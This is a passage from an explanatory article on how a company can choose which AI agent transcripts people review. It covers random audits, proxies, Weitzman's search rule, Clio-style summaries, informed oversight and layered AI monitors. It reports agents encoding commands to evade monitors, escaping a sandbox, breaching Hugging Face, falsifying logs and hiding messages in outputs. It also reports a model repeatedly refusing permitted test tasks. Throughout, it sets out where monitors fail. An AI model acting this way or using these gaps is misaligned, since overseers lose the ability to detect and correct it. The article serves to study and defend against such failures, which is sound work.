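They also give unbiased estimates of how often faults occur, if the company weights them correctly. Tan and colleagues similarly recommend that people using their method fully review a random fraction of cases, because an AI tends to repeat its errors across many cases and its scores alone would not reveal them.

#### Looking for novelty

A selector can instead look for transcripts unlike any that reviewers have already seen. This doesn't require a model of what the overseer cares about, and it can find a single strange run that 20 random reviews would almost certainly miss. But it requires a measure of how different two transcripts are, and that measure will miss some differences. If it mostly reflects subject matter, it will rate a routine database job in which the agent shares a password as similar to every other database job.

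Most unusual runs are also likely to be harmless. If a log contains 60 kinds of harmless oddity, such as corrupted output or an agent that switches language, novelty search could use 60 reviews on them before it finds one new fault. BALD did poorly on large pools because it picked the most remote cases, and novelty search could fail the same way. But that test measured how well a model predicted typical cases, while novelty search aims to find concerns that the model lacks. The company might give novelty search 10 reviews and see whether they find anything the random reviews missed.

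Comparing descriptions of behaviour may work better than comparing raw text. Docent's analysis plans can use a language model to describe what each agent did and then group the descriptions. A reviewer could then open one transcript from each unfamiliar group. However, only what the descriptions mention can make a transcript look unfamiliar, so if the language model leaves out the password, the grouping cannot reflect it.

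#### Asking the overseer

In an hour, which costs as much as two and a half reviews, an overseer can name concerns that might take hundreds of reviews to infer. Shankar and colleagues provide some evidence that naming concerns helps. They compared a fully automatic system for writing checks with their own tool, which lets a person choose the criteria first. For product descriptions, nine automatic checks caught 49% of the bad outputs, while four checks based on chosen criteria caught 73%, with the same rate of false alarms. For summaries of medical calls, both kinds of checks caught 33%. The researchers chose the criteria and graded the outputs themselves, so they had a clearer idea of what they wanted than most overseers would.

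Suggestions make such questions easier to answer. Eight of the nine practitioners were pleasantly surprised by how well a language model's proposed criteria matched their own, and one said it cured their writer's block. But several wished they had looked at outputs first. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," another said of a criterion. The company would probably learn more if the overseer spent the hour reading short extracts from varied runs, some chosen at random, and saying what bothered her about each. An assistant that picks the extracts or drafts the criteria may influence what she notices, so it should not be the only source of either.

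She can also put some concerns outside the selector's control. Tan and colleagues recommend that the people responsible for a decision protect factors such as ethics, safety, privacy and legal compliance, so that a person always assesses them whatever the formula gives. In their data, protecting ethics added one question per paper and changed the average error by no more than 0.0071 points. The company could ask every reviewer whether the agent exposed private data. This would add little to a 24-minute review, but it would cover only the 100 transcripts that people review. To cover all 10,000, the company would have to run a check for exposed data on each transcript and reserve some reviews for what the check finds. It would still need its random reviews, because the protected list cannot include faults no one has thought of.

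## Judging content the selector cannot inspect

A check for exposed private data can cover all 10,000 transcripts only if a model can read and judge each one. Several obstacles can prevent this, and people often treat them as one.

The most common reason a selector cannot inspect content is that nobody has reviewed the transcript yet. A model may have processed every word, but the overseer's verdict doesn't exist until a reviewer gives one. In other cases, privacy or confidentiality rules forbid reading the transcript, perhaps because the agent handled patients' records. Some transcripts are too long to process. Others are readable but too hard for the selector to understand, such as one containing a change to encryption code that would take a specialist a day to assess. Some records are missing or false because the logging failed or something altered the log.

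These five cases need different remedies. A transcript without a verdict needs reviewers' time, a barred one needs permission, and a long one needs computing power, but none of these will fix a false record. If the selector treats a false record as one nobody has read yet, a reviewer will spend 24 minutes reviewing events that never happened.

### Selecting by proxy

In every case the selector has to work from a proxy, meaning something it can observe in place of what it wants to know. The proxy might be a run's length, the tools it used, its error codes or a summary. Let $Z$ be the proxy for a transcript and $V$ the value of reviewing it. If the values of separate reviews simply add up, the best the selector can do is rank transcripts by

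$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid Z],$$

the average value of a review among transcripts with that proxy.

Suppose the company can see only whether a run used the customer database and whether it ended in an error. Let $V$ be the harm a review uncovers, in arbitrary units. All figures are invented.

| What the selector can see | Transcripts | Chance of a fault | Average harm of a fault | Expected value of a review |
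|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database used, run completed | 800 | 4% | 10 | 0.40 |
| Database used, ended in error | 200 | 20% | 1 | 0.20 |
| No database, ended in error | 1,000 | 3% | 1 | 0.03 |
| No database, run completed | 8,000 | 0.5% | 2 | 0.01 |

The database runs that ended in error are the most likely to be faulty, but their faults do little harm because the runs stopped early. If the company reviewed 100 of those runs, it would find, on average, 20 faults that did 20 units of harm in total. If it reviewed 100 completed database runs instead, it would find only 4 faults, but they would account for 40 units of harm.

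About 32 of the 800 completed database runs are faulty, but the selector cannot identify them. Any rule that uses only $Z$ must give transcripts with the same $Z$ the same chance of selection, so it can pick 100 of the 800 at random but cannot make the faulty ones more likely to be picked.

Information theory has a general form of this limit, the data-processing inequality. Let $Y$ record whether a transcript is faulty, and let $g(Z)$ be anything that the selector computes from the proxy. Then

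$$I(Y;g(Z)) \le I(Y;Z).$$

In the example, the uncertainty about whether a random transcript is faulty has an entropy of 0.108 bits, and the proxy removes 0.018 bits of it, or 17%. A larger model or a better embedding of the same two facts cannot raise that figure.

A better model can still help by estimating $\mathbb{E}[V\mid Z]$ more accurately from few examples. For instance, it may use the fact that a certain error code usually follows a failed login. This improves the ranking of groups but leaves the members of each group indistinguishable. To separate them, the company has to collect a richer proxy, such as the number of database rows each run changed, or open some of the transcripts.

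### Cheap labels and expensive ones

The most reliable source for the fault rates in the table is a random sample of transcripts that people review in full. The company pairs each verdict with that transcript's proxy, fits a predictor to some of the pairs, and tests it on the rest. If people reviewed only the transcripts that the predictor ranked highly, they could not check whether its low rankings were correct.

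One hundred reviews spread evenly over this log would be too few. They would include only two database runs that ended in error, and reviewers would find 1.4 faults on average. Weighted samples from each group would help, but would still yield very few faults to learn from.

Christiano suggested a way to stretch scarce labels in *Semi-supervised learning from side information* (2016). His idea was a ladder of increasingly expensive labels, in which plentiful cheap labels help a model to predict the scarce expensive ones. The company might divide its 40 hours like this:

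| Label | Transcripts | Reviewer time |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10,000 | None |
| AI-written summary and score | 10,000 | None |
| Two-minute skim by a person | 300 | 10 hours |
| Full review of 24 minutes | 60 | 24 hours |
| Two-hour review by a specialist | 3 | 6 hours |

A model learns from the 300 skims to predict what a person would conclude from skimming a transcript, and makes that prediction for every transcript in the log. The 60 full reviews, drawn at random from the 300, show how reliable the skims are. If reviewers find faults in 5 of the 50 transcripts that looked fine in a skim, the company can expect about one in ten of the model's "fine" predictions to be wrong, even if the model predicts skims perfectly. The company can also look for signs that distinguish those five, although five cases are too few to establish a complicated pattern.

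The ladder depends on its top labels, which are the scarcest. If skims wrongly cleared 5% of all transcripts, 60 full reviews would expose about three mistakes, with only a 5% chance of exposing none. But if full reviews made mistakes equally often, the three specialist reviews would have only a 14% chance of exposing one. For faults that only a specialist can see, the company's model would be well tested, but against the judgement of reviewers who cannot see them.

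If nobody may read a transcript, reviewers can see only an AI-written summary of it, or only its metadata if the rules exclude models too. The company could apply a predictor that it trained on readable transcripts, but it could not check whether runs involving patients' records fail in the same way as the readable ones.

### Weitzman's rule for sealed boxes

Ranking by $\mathbb{E}[V\mid Z]$ assumes that every find counts, but sometimes only the biggest one does. Suppose the company wants to find the worst thing an agent did last month, to decide how serious its problem is. Once it has found a run in which an agent wiped a customer's records, finding a dozen smaller faults adds nothing.

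Weitzman solved this kind of problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). In his version, a searcher named Pandora faces several closed boxes, each containing a prize of unknown size. She knows what each box costs to open and the odds of the prizes it might hold. She opens boxes one at a time, stops when she likes, and keeps only the best prize she has found.

Weitzman gave each box an index, which he called its reservation price. Imagine that Pandora already holds a certain prize worth $z$. Opening a box with prize $X$ benefits her only if $X$ exceeds $z$, and then only by the difference. The index is the value of $z$ at which the expected benefit exactly equals the opening cost $c$. Leaving out delays and interest, which Weitzman included, it solves

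$$c = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(X-z,\,0)\right].$$

The rule is to open the boxes in order from highest index to lowest, and to stop once the best prize so far exceeds the index of every box still closed.

Suppose two transcripts each cost 1 to open. The first has a 20% chance of containing a fault of severity 10, and otherwise contains no fault. Its index solves $0.2(10-z)=1$, so $z=5$. The second certainly contains a fault of severity 4, so its index solves $4-z=1$, which gives $z=3$. The company should open the risky transcript first, even though its expected value after costs is only 1, compared with 3 for the safe transcript.

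If the company starts with the risky transcript, it finds the severe fault 20% of the time and stops. Otherwise it opens the safe one as well. The expected value is $-1+0.2\times10+0.8\times(4-1)=3.4$. If it starts with the safe transcript, it should always open the risky one too, because its prize of 4 is below the risky transcript's index of 5. The expected value is then $-2+0.2\times10+0.8\times4=3.2$. Both orders end with the same prize, but starting with the risky transcript saves the second opening cost one time in five.

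No other policy can do better than 3.4. The survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) describes a later proof that caps each prize at its box's index and shows that no policy can do better than the expected maximum of the capped prizes. Here one capped prize is 5 with a 20% chance and the other is always 3, so the limit is $0.2\times5+0.8\times3=3.4$.

Weitzman's example concerns two technologies for making the same product. One is cheaper and quicker to develop, has higher expected savings and is less risky, yet the best plan starts with the other. That plan is worth 56.3, slightly more than the 55.9 for the best plan that starts with the safer technology and the 55.5 for developing the safer one alone.

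The index is also sensitive to the chance of a severe fault, which is the figure the company knows least about. If that chance is 10% instead of 20%, the risky transcript's index falls from 5 to 0. It is below the safe transcript's index of 3 whenever the chance is under about 14%.

#### Where the rule stops applying

The rule fits a search for one worst case in which reading has a cost, the company can stop early, and each transcript reveals nothing about the others. A log review with a fixed budget does not meet the second condition. Weitzman noted that his rule is not optimal when Pandora may open only some of the boxes. If the company can review only one transcript, it should open the safe one, for a net value of 3. The rule gives the best order for reviewing a given list of 100 transcripts, but it does not determine which 100 to pick from 10,000.

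The rule also doesn't apply if the contents are related, as they are when agents run the same script. Opening one transcript then changes the odds for others, and Weitzman expected the best strategy to be very complicated. He thought it plausible that, other things being equal, a box with many related boxes should be opened earlier because of what it reveals about them.

Counting faults or repairing all of them is a different problem because every fault matters. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) considers payoffs that depend on more than the best prize, and notes that Weitzman did not expect his rule to extend to them. If the fault needs repair, the company should go back to ranking by expected value.

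Weitzman also assumed that Pandora must open a box before she can take its prize. Doval (2017) dropped this assumption in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* and found that both the order in which she should open boxes and the point at which she should stop can change. The company has a similar option if it can act on an unread transcript, for example by resetting a password because the metadata suggests a leak. If such an action causes little trouble, reading the transcript first may waste a review.

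### Summaries of conversations that people may not read

If rules bar people from reading transcripts but allow a model to process them, the model can pass on a summary. Clio is a system of this kind that Anthropic built to study conversations with its assistant, Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. It has instructions to leave out private information. Ordinary code records simpler facts, such as the number of turns.
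2. Another model converts the answers to one question into embeddings, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and short description, again with instructions to omit anything private.
5. A further model checks the descriptions and removes groups that still reveal private information.
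6. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, which analysts explore on a map or as a tree.

In ordinary use, the analysts see only aggregate information, not individual conversations. For example, they might see that several thousand people asked for help with debugging and how often a safety classifier flagged those conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages whose topics they knew. Clio assigned 94% to the right one of 20 broad categories, compared with 5% for guessing. On a second set about harmful topics, with 18 categories, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers suspect that accuracy fell partly because Claude's tendency to avoid such material affected Clio and made the artificial data worse.

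Researchers used an AI auditor to check material from 5,000 real conversations for private information. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. The share fell to about 1.5% after the first summaries and to zero in the final group descriptions. The auditor was right on 98% of 1,237 test cases, but the researchers had made the private cases by inserting invented details into harmless descriptions, and leaks that occur naturally might be harder to spot.

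#### What grouping hides

The company could use the groups to direct its 100 reviews. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged each group's conversations with how concerning Claude rated them. The two scores mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers wrongly flagged many conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. Groups where the scores disagree would be a good place to use a few reviews, if someone has permission to read the conversations.

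Grouping can also expose behaviour that looks innocent in any single conversation. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules on its own, but together they showed a coordinated scheme, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

Clio can miss rare faults. If the minimum group size were 50, the company would never see a group of 10 seriously faulty transcripts, because Clio would either discard it or absorb those runs into a larger group with an ordinary description. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore turns off the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. These changes make Clio better at finding faults but remove some of the privacy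 protection that justified using it.

Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights". Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports a pilot in which three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations without reading any of them. One group, the non-profit METR, used logs from the coding agent Claude Code, which resemble the company's transcripts much more than ordinary chats do. The researchers first tested their questions on a public collection of conversations, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data, and these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations.

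The wording of a question can lead Claude to report faults that aren't there. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation and doesn't allow the answer "none", Claude will find one in each. The descriptions can exaggerate further, turning agreement with a user into "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic advises against using these groups to estimate how common a harm is. It adds that the original accuracy figures apply to conversation topics and do not support judgements about how a model behaved. The 94% therefore gives the company no assurance that a similar system would recognize a careless agent.

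#### Stronger privacy and its price

Clio's protections reduce the risk of a leak but do not set a mathematical limit on it. Testers at Imperial College London spent two weeks on the groups from the pilot and could not identify any user. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered private details from a local copy of Clio in up to 65% of cases. They dispute that the audit rules out such attacks, which Anthropic considers impractical.

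Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, offer an alternative with a formal guarantee, called differential privacy. Let $M(x)$ be the system's output on a log $x$, and let $x'$ be the same log with one conversation added or removed. For any set of outputs $E$, the guarantee is

$$\Pr[M(x)\in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(x')\in E]+\delta.$$

Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that no single conversation can change the output much. Urania achieves this by adding random noise when it places the groups and counts their members. A language model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the final description receives only the most frequent keywords, so it cannot repeat a private detail from a conversation. The privacy guarantee holds even if the language models don't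 follow their instructions.

The same guarantee prevents the system from reliably finding a single fault. Suppose $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta$ is negligible, and the system would raise an alarm 1% of the time on a log with no faults. Adding one disastrous transcript to that log can raise the alarm rate to at most 2.7%. A selector cannot both hide every individual run and point out a single faulty one, so the company has to decide who may read the transcripts behind the summaries.

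One customer may also account for many runs. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) notes that protecting a user with several conversations requires limiting each user's contribution. Without a limit, the factor of 2.7 for one transcript grows to about 22,000 for ten, which gives the customer no protection.

### Transcripts that are too long

Cost is part of the problem with long transcripts, but a smaller part than it seems. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each cost about $49. At the price they used for the small model that reads the conversations, reading 10,000 agent transcripts of 65,000 tokens each would cost about $160.

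The greater difficulty is that a model may leave out something important when it summarizes a long record. Tamkin and colleagues had people compare 200 conversations with their summaries, and found 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the inaccurate ones were of long conversations on several topics, and omitted some of the user's requests. They usually kept any harmful requests. This is encouraging for finding obvious misuse, but agent transcripts are far longer, and a summary may omit that an agent passed on a password at step 60 because it looked like a minor detail.

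A selector that sees only a summary of each run cannot consider anything the summary omits. It gives two runs with the same summary the same rank, even if the agent leaked a password in one of them. Reading random extracts avoids relying on a model's judgment of what matters, but often misses faults. In a run of 73 messages, 10 random messages have a 14% chance of including the only one that shows a fault. If five messages show the fault, the chance of including at least one of them is 53%.

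A model can instead read the whole run in sections and take notes on each. This takes more compute, and it can still miss a fault that no single section reveals, such as an agent reading a secret early on and using it much later. A list of every file, password and address the agent touched would help connect the sections. Unlike a barred or missing record, a long transcript still contains the evidence, so the company can go back and read a suspicious part in full.

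### Reading without understanding

Reading more does not help a selector that cannot judge what it reads. Christiano called a central version of this difficulty the informed oversight problem. In this problem, an overseer rewards an agent according to how good the agent's work seems. Even an overseer more capable than the agent may be unable to tell good work from bad, because the overseer cannot work out from the result everything the agent did to produce it.

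The Arbital entry *Informed oversight* gives the example of an agent that makes pictures of cats. The overseer wants pictures without hidden messages but cannot detect them, so it has to give pictures with and without them the same score. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to avoid hidden messages.

A selector that ranks such pictures for review has the same problem. It cannot extract the evidence in the file, so for practical purposes a clean picture and one with a hidden message have the same proxy. Unlike with barred or missing content, the data-processing inequality does not rule out success here, because a better detector or the key to the hidden message could still reveal what the picture contains.

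The agent might supply that key. In another of Arbital's examples, an agent fills in part of a Sudoku grid, and the overseer cannot easily tell whether the entries belong to a full solution. A commenter points out that the agent can prove they do by showing the rest of the grid. But an agent has no short way to prove that a picture contains no hidden message. It could easily prove that a picture does contain one, but it has little reason to offer evidence against itself. Arbital also considers giving the overseer the same information as the agent by letting the overseer see the agent's thinking, but the overseer would then have to understand how the agent thinks.

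This suggests that the company should ask agents to attach evidence when a claim has a short proof, such as a test anyone can run. Such evidence helps less with claims that something is absent, such as "this code has no security hole".

#### Making the agent vary its answers

*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective*, a post on the same problem, proposes rewarding the agent for variety as well as for high scores, so that it has to spread its choices over all the answers that look good. Without the reward for variety, if many different answers get the top score and some are secretly bad, the agent may settle on a bad one and produce it every time.

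In standard notation, let $B(y)$ be the overseer's score for an answer $y$, let $d$ be the agent's probability distribution over answers, and let $q$ be a reference distribution. The agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim d}[B(y)]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,q),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $d$ departs from $q$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for departing. This has a single best solution, in which $d(y)$ is proportional to $q(y)e^{B(y)/\lambda}$. A large $\lambda$ makes the agent imitate the reference distribution, and a small one makes it chase the score. If $q$ treats all answers alike, the penalty amounts to a reward for entropy, and answers with equal scores are equally likely. An agent could no longer produce only pictures with hidden messages if clean ones score just as well.

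A commenter objected that the best solution is still bad if flawed answers outnumber sound ones. They could easily do so, because a sound plan may have to get every step right, while a plan with one subtle mistake can vary widely in its other steps. If 100 sound plans and 900 flawed ones all get the same score, the ideal agent chooses a flawed plan 90% of the time. The proposer agreed that someone would have to design the task so that the resulting mixture was desirable.

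The commenter thought measuring variety during training was a more basic difficulty. A second model could estimate how common each answer is, but it would have the same weakness as the overseer. If it cannot distinguish pictures with hidden messages from clean ones, it cannot detect that the agent makes only pictures with hidden messages, and so cannot penalize the agent for it.

The proposer suggested having the agent state the probability of each bit of its answer before a random draw settles that bit, which makes the entropy easy to calculate. Since this may be hard for complicated answers, a second version builds each answer from random choices through reversible steps. The steps can leave behind extra bits, and the agent receives a penalty for each one. The commenter then asked about an agent that uses a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to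 undo. Its leftover bits contain less randomness than the same number of random bits would, so the penalty is larger than the randomness it should cancel. The proposer conceded that the method would not work in that case.

This exchange makes the entropy proposal hard to recommend, but variety could still help. If flawed answers are rare among those that look good, an agent forced to spread its choices would pick fewer flawed ones. Nobody in the discussion offered an experiment or a way to tell whether a given task meets this condition.

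Saunders designed a possible test in *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*. An agent has to alter data so that nobody can predict a sensitive fact from it, while a second goal encourages the agent to keep that fact in a form its own network can decode. The overseer sees the true answers for half of each batch and tries to predict the rest. If the overseer fails while the agent's network succeeds, the agent has hidden something the overseer can't find. The overseer could then use the agent's network as an explanation and measure how much the overseer had missed. Saunders expected the setup to demonstrate the problem but reported no results.

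Neither the proposal nor the proposed test helps the company choose among existing transcripts. For those, it can have specialists review a few drawn at random from areas where the selector is weak.

### Missing and false records

The company can at least tell when a transcript is missing. If 300 of its 10,000 transcripts are missing and 97 of the remaining 9,700 are faulty, the total number of faulty transcripts is between 97 and 397. Reviewing more of the surviving transcripts cannot narrow that range, and runs that crash or delete files may be the most likely to lose their logs. The company should count missing transcripts as a separate group and find out why they are missing, instead of letting the selector skip them.

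A false record is worse because it can look complete. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, encountered redacted or falsified records in a 2026 investigation of AI agents. Careful reading may reveal a contradiction, but if the false account is consistent, no selector that sees only the transcript can tell it from an honest one.

The remedy is to compare the transcript with a second record that the agent could not change. Suppose a transcript describes a routine update, but the database's own log shows that 400 rows disappeared at the same time. This mismatch is a signal that the transcript alone could not provide, and the selector should send the run straight to a reviewer. Such checks cover only events that leave a trace elsewhere, and they have to run before the agent can alter both records. This timing matters most if the agent has reasons to withhold something.

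### Matching methods to cases

The methods overlap, but each has a case where it does most good.

| Method | Where it helps most | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by a proxy | Unread transcripts; barred ones if metadata is available | Faults that leave no trace in the proxy |
| Ladder of labels | Unread transcripts; work that only specialists understand | Barred transcripts, which can't be given the expensive labels |
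| Weitzman's rule | Unread transcripts, in a search for one worst case | Fixed budgets, related runs, and searches where every fault counts |
| Grouped summaries, as in Clio | Barred transcripts; long ones, with some omissions | Single rare faults |
| Evidence supplied by the agent | Work that is hard to judge but easy to prove right | Claims that something is absent |
| Entropy objective | Possibly the training of agents whose work is hard to judge | Tasks where flawed answers outnumber sound ones |
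| Independent records | Missing or false transcripts | Events that left no other trace |

One run can have several of these obstacles at once, so the order of the checks matters. The company should first compare the transcript with other records, because every other method depends on its contents being true. It should then decide who or what may read the transcript. A longer summary or a specialist's opinion is worth paying for only after those two steps.

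## AI monitors that choose what people read

If the rules let a model read full transcripts, the company can have a monitor read all 10,000. The monitor assigns each transcript a category, such as "unauthorized access" or "misleading report", and a severity, usually by following a written rubric. People then review only the transcripts that pass a threshold. The threshold can differ between categories, because a 5% chance that an agent stole customer data may deserve a review more than a 60% chance that it wrote a sloppy summary.

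OpenAI runs a monitor of this kind on its own coding agents. In March 2026 it said that the monitor, which then used GPT-5.4 Thinking, covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor had access to everything the agent saw and did, including its recorded reasoning, and the more severe cases went to people for review within 30 minutes. It caught agents encoding their commands to get past monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had not found any real case of sabotage or scheming.

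The 99.9% refers only to internal coding. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring did not cover all training runs and other uses of models with tools. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than research. An accurate coverage figure can therefore exclude the kind of work in which an incident begins.

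### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains a serious fault, and the monitor catches 95% of faulty runs and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. In the company's log, it has a 95% chance of flagging the faulty run, and it also flags about 100 of the 9,999 sound runs. Only 0.94% of its flags are right. In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of runs are faulty and the monitor flags a fraction $s$ of those and a fraction $f$ of the sound ones, then

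$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}.$$

The table varies the three numbers, all of them invented.

| Faulty runs per 10,000 | Faults caught | Sound runs flagged | Expected flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1% | 101 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 1% | 101 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 95% | 0.1% | 11 | 8.7% |
| 1 | 95% | 0.01% | 2 | 49% |
| 10 | 95% | 1% | 109 | 8.7% |
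| 100 | 95% | 1% | 194 | 49% |

Reducing a monitor's false alarms greatly raises the share of its flags that are correct, while catching every fault barely changes it. But for half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the fault rate.

A monitor can still be very useful when 99% of its flags are wrong. Reviewers who read 100 of its 101 flagged transcripts have about a 94% chance of reading the one faulty transcript, compared with 1% if they read 100 transcripts chosen at random.

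Reading every flag becomes difficult when there are many runs. A million runs a month would produce about 10,100 flags, and reading them at 24 minutes each would take about 4,000 hours, a month's work for 25 people. Anselm Küsters makes a similar point about monitoring agents' reasoning in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep. He argues that detecting bad behaviour in one run is different from raising usable alerts across millions, and concludes that such monitoring offers little practical protection. The figures above support his distinction, but how much protection monitoring offers depends on the false-alarm rate, which a developer can lower by checking flags again before people read them.

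### How the budget sets the threshold

Most monitors can give a score instead of a yes or no, so the company can choose how high a score must be before a person reads the transcript. The figures below, again invented, show what different thresholds might do in a log with 10 faulty transcripts.

| Lowest score sent to people | Faulty runs sent | Sound runs sent | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
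| 30 | 10 | 990 | 400 |
| 60 | 9 | 241 | 100 |
| 80 | 7 | 93 | 40 |
| 95 | 4 | 16 | 8 |

With 40 hours of review time, the company has to set the threshold at 80, and three faulty runs go unread. If it reserves 20 reviews for a random audit, it has to set the threshold slightly higher. If the number of transcripts doubles but the review hours stay the same, 200 transcripts would meet the threshold of 80, and reviewers could read only 100 of them. The company would have to raise the threshold, and the share of faults that reach a reviewer would fall from 70% to somewhere between 40% and 70%, even though the monitor is as good as before.

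A threshold set this way reflects how many reviewers the company has, but people can easily mistake it for a judgement about which runs are serious. The company can check whether its review budget is too small by looking at the transcripts just below the threshold. Suppose it is willing to use up to 50 reviewer hours to find one more serious fault. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 takes 60 more hours and finds two more faults, or 30 hours per fault, so the company should pay for the extra reviews. Lowering it further to 30 would take another 300 hours to find one more fault, which is well over the limit.

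With a finished log, the company could take the 100 highest scores. But a developer that wants to stop an agent while it is still working has to set the threshold in advance, and the flags may then arrive unevenly, since one incident can set off hundreds in an afternoon. Grouping flags that share a cause helps, because a person who has read a few of them usually knows what to do about the rest.

### Monitors in layers

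To cut false alarms without paying for a thorough check of every run, a developer can put a cheap monitor in front of more expensive ones. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers, with people after the last. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* gives details of how the first three work:

1. Small classifiers called activation probes look at patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI has tuned them to miss as little as possible, even at the cost of false alarms.
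2. A model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and looks for deception, unauthorized actions and attempts to manipulate tests.
3. An investigative agent studies whatever the reviewing model flags. It can read the agent's other transcripts, reconstruct the order of events and run code in an isolated environment.

The most important training runs and internal coding traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models did.

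Suppose the probes catch 95% of faults and flag 5% of sound runs, and the next layer catches 90% of the faults it receives and flags 1% of the sound runs. If one run in 10,000 has a fault, the probes flag about 501 of every 10,000 runs, and the next layer flags about 6 of those. Roughly one in seven of the final flags is right, compared with one in a hundred. The two layers together catch 85.5% of faults, because each misses some.

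The 1% false-alarm rate for the second layer is probably too low. The sound runs that reach this layer have already misled the probes, and they may mislead the reviewing model for the same reasons. If the model flags 10% of these sound runs, 51 runs get through and fewer than 2% of the flags are correct. Developers should therefore measure each layer's false-alarm rate on the runs that reach it.

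### Measuring what the monitor misses

Reviewers find a monitor's false alarms when they read the transcripts it flags, but they don't see the faults it misses, so a developer has to look for those separately.

One test compares the monitor's flags with faults that people found without its help. OpenAI said in March that its monitor had flagged everything its employees had independently reported, along with behaviour they had not reported. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were 20, the 13.9% upper limit for 20 clean reviews would apply to missed cases too, so perfect agreement would show only that the monitor probably catches at least 86% of such cases.

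Even that would apply only to the kinds of faults that employees notice. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, an employee will see it and a monitor probably will too, but both might miss a small security hole in working code. The test is also weaker if developers used the same reports to improve the monitor.

Another way to test a monitor is to review some of the runs it didn't flag. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI sends the next layer of review a random 5% of the activity that its probes clear. This is a weighted audit with a model as the first reviewer, so it can cover far more runs than people could. But if the probes miss 5 faults in a million runs, a random 5% has only a 23% chance of including any of them. If the next layer finds nothing in the sample, there could still be about 60 missed faults, since each run in the sample stands for 20. The next layer will also miss any fault it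 can't recognize, however many runs it reads.

Developers can also test monitors on records of old incidents. OpenAI ran its new monitors on the recorded activity from July. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied the incident closely, and a monitor that misses most incidents could still catch this one. OpenAI also tests its monitors with simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system. Simulated attacks can supply many more test cases, but they cover only the attacks that somebody thought of.

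A September incident was a better test because nobody knew about it in advance. A model in training used a misconfigured network service to reach the live internet. Business Today reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. This too is a single case, and incidents that the monitor missed would not appear in such an account unless somebody found them by other means.

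An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), reported that a cybersecurity tool had alerted OpenAI on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for its most serious alerts, under which staff are paged at any hour and expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A false alarm can therefore stop safe work, so the threshold for a page has to be much higher than for an ordinary review.

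### Faults in 6,390 test transcripts

People can find some faults without an AI monitor. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined 6,390 transcripts to find out whether models' scores on cybersecurity tasks reflected what they could do. The transcripts came from nine models, each of which had attempted each of 71 tasks 10 times.

Researchers first read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks and noticed that some models refused to work, while others gave up partway and wrote long messages to a user who was not there. They then looked for the same patterns in simple data on all the transcripts, such as the number of messages and the tools each model used. About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were variants of a refusal. The model also called the tool for submitting answers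 60,000 times in 710 attempts, mostly to decline the task. Its low score therefore partly reflected how often it refused.

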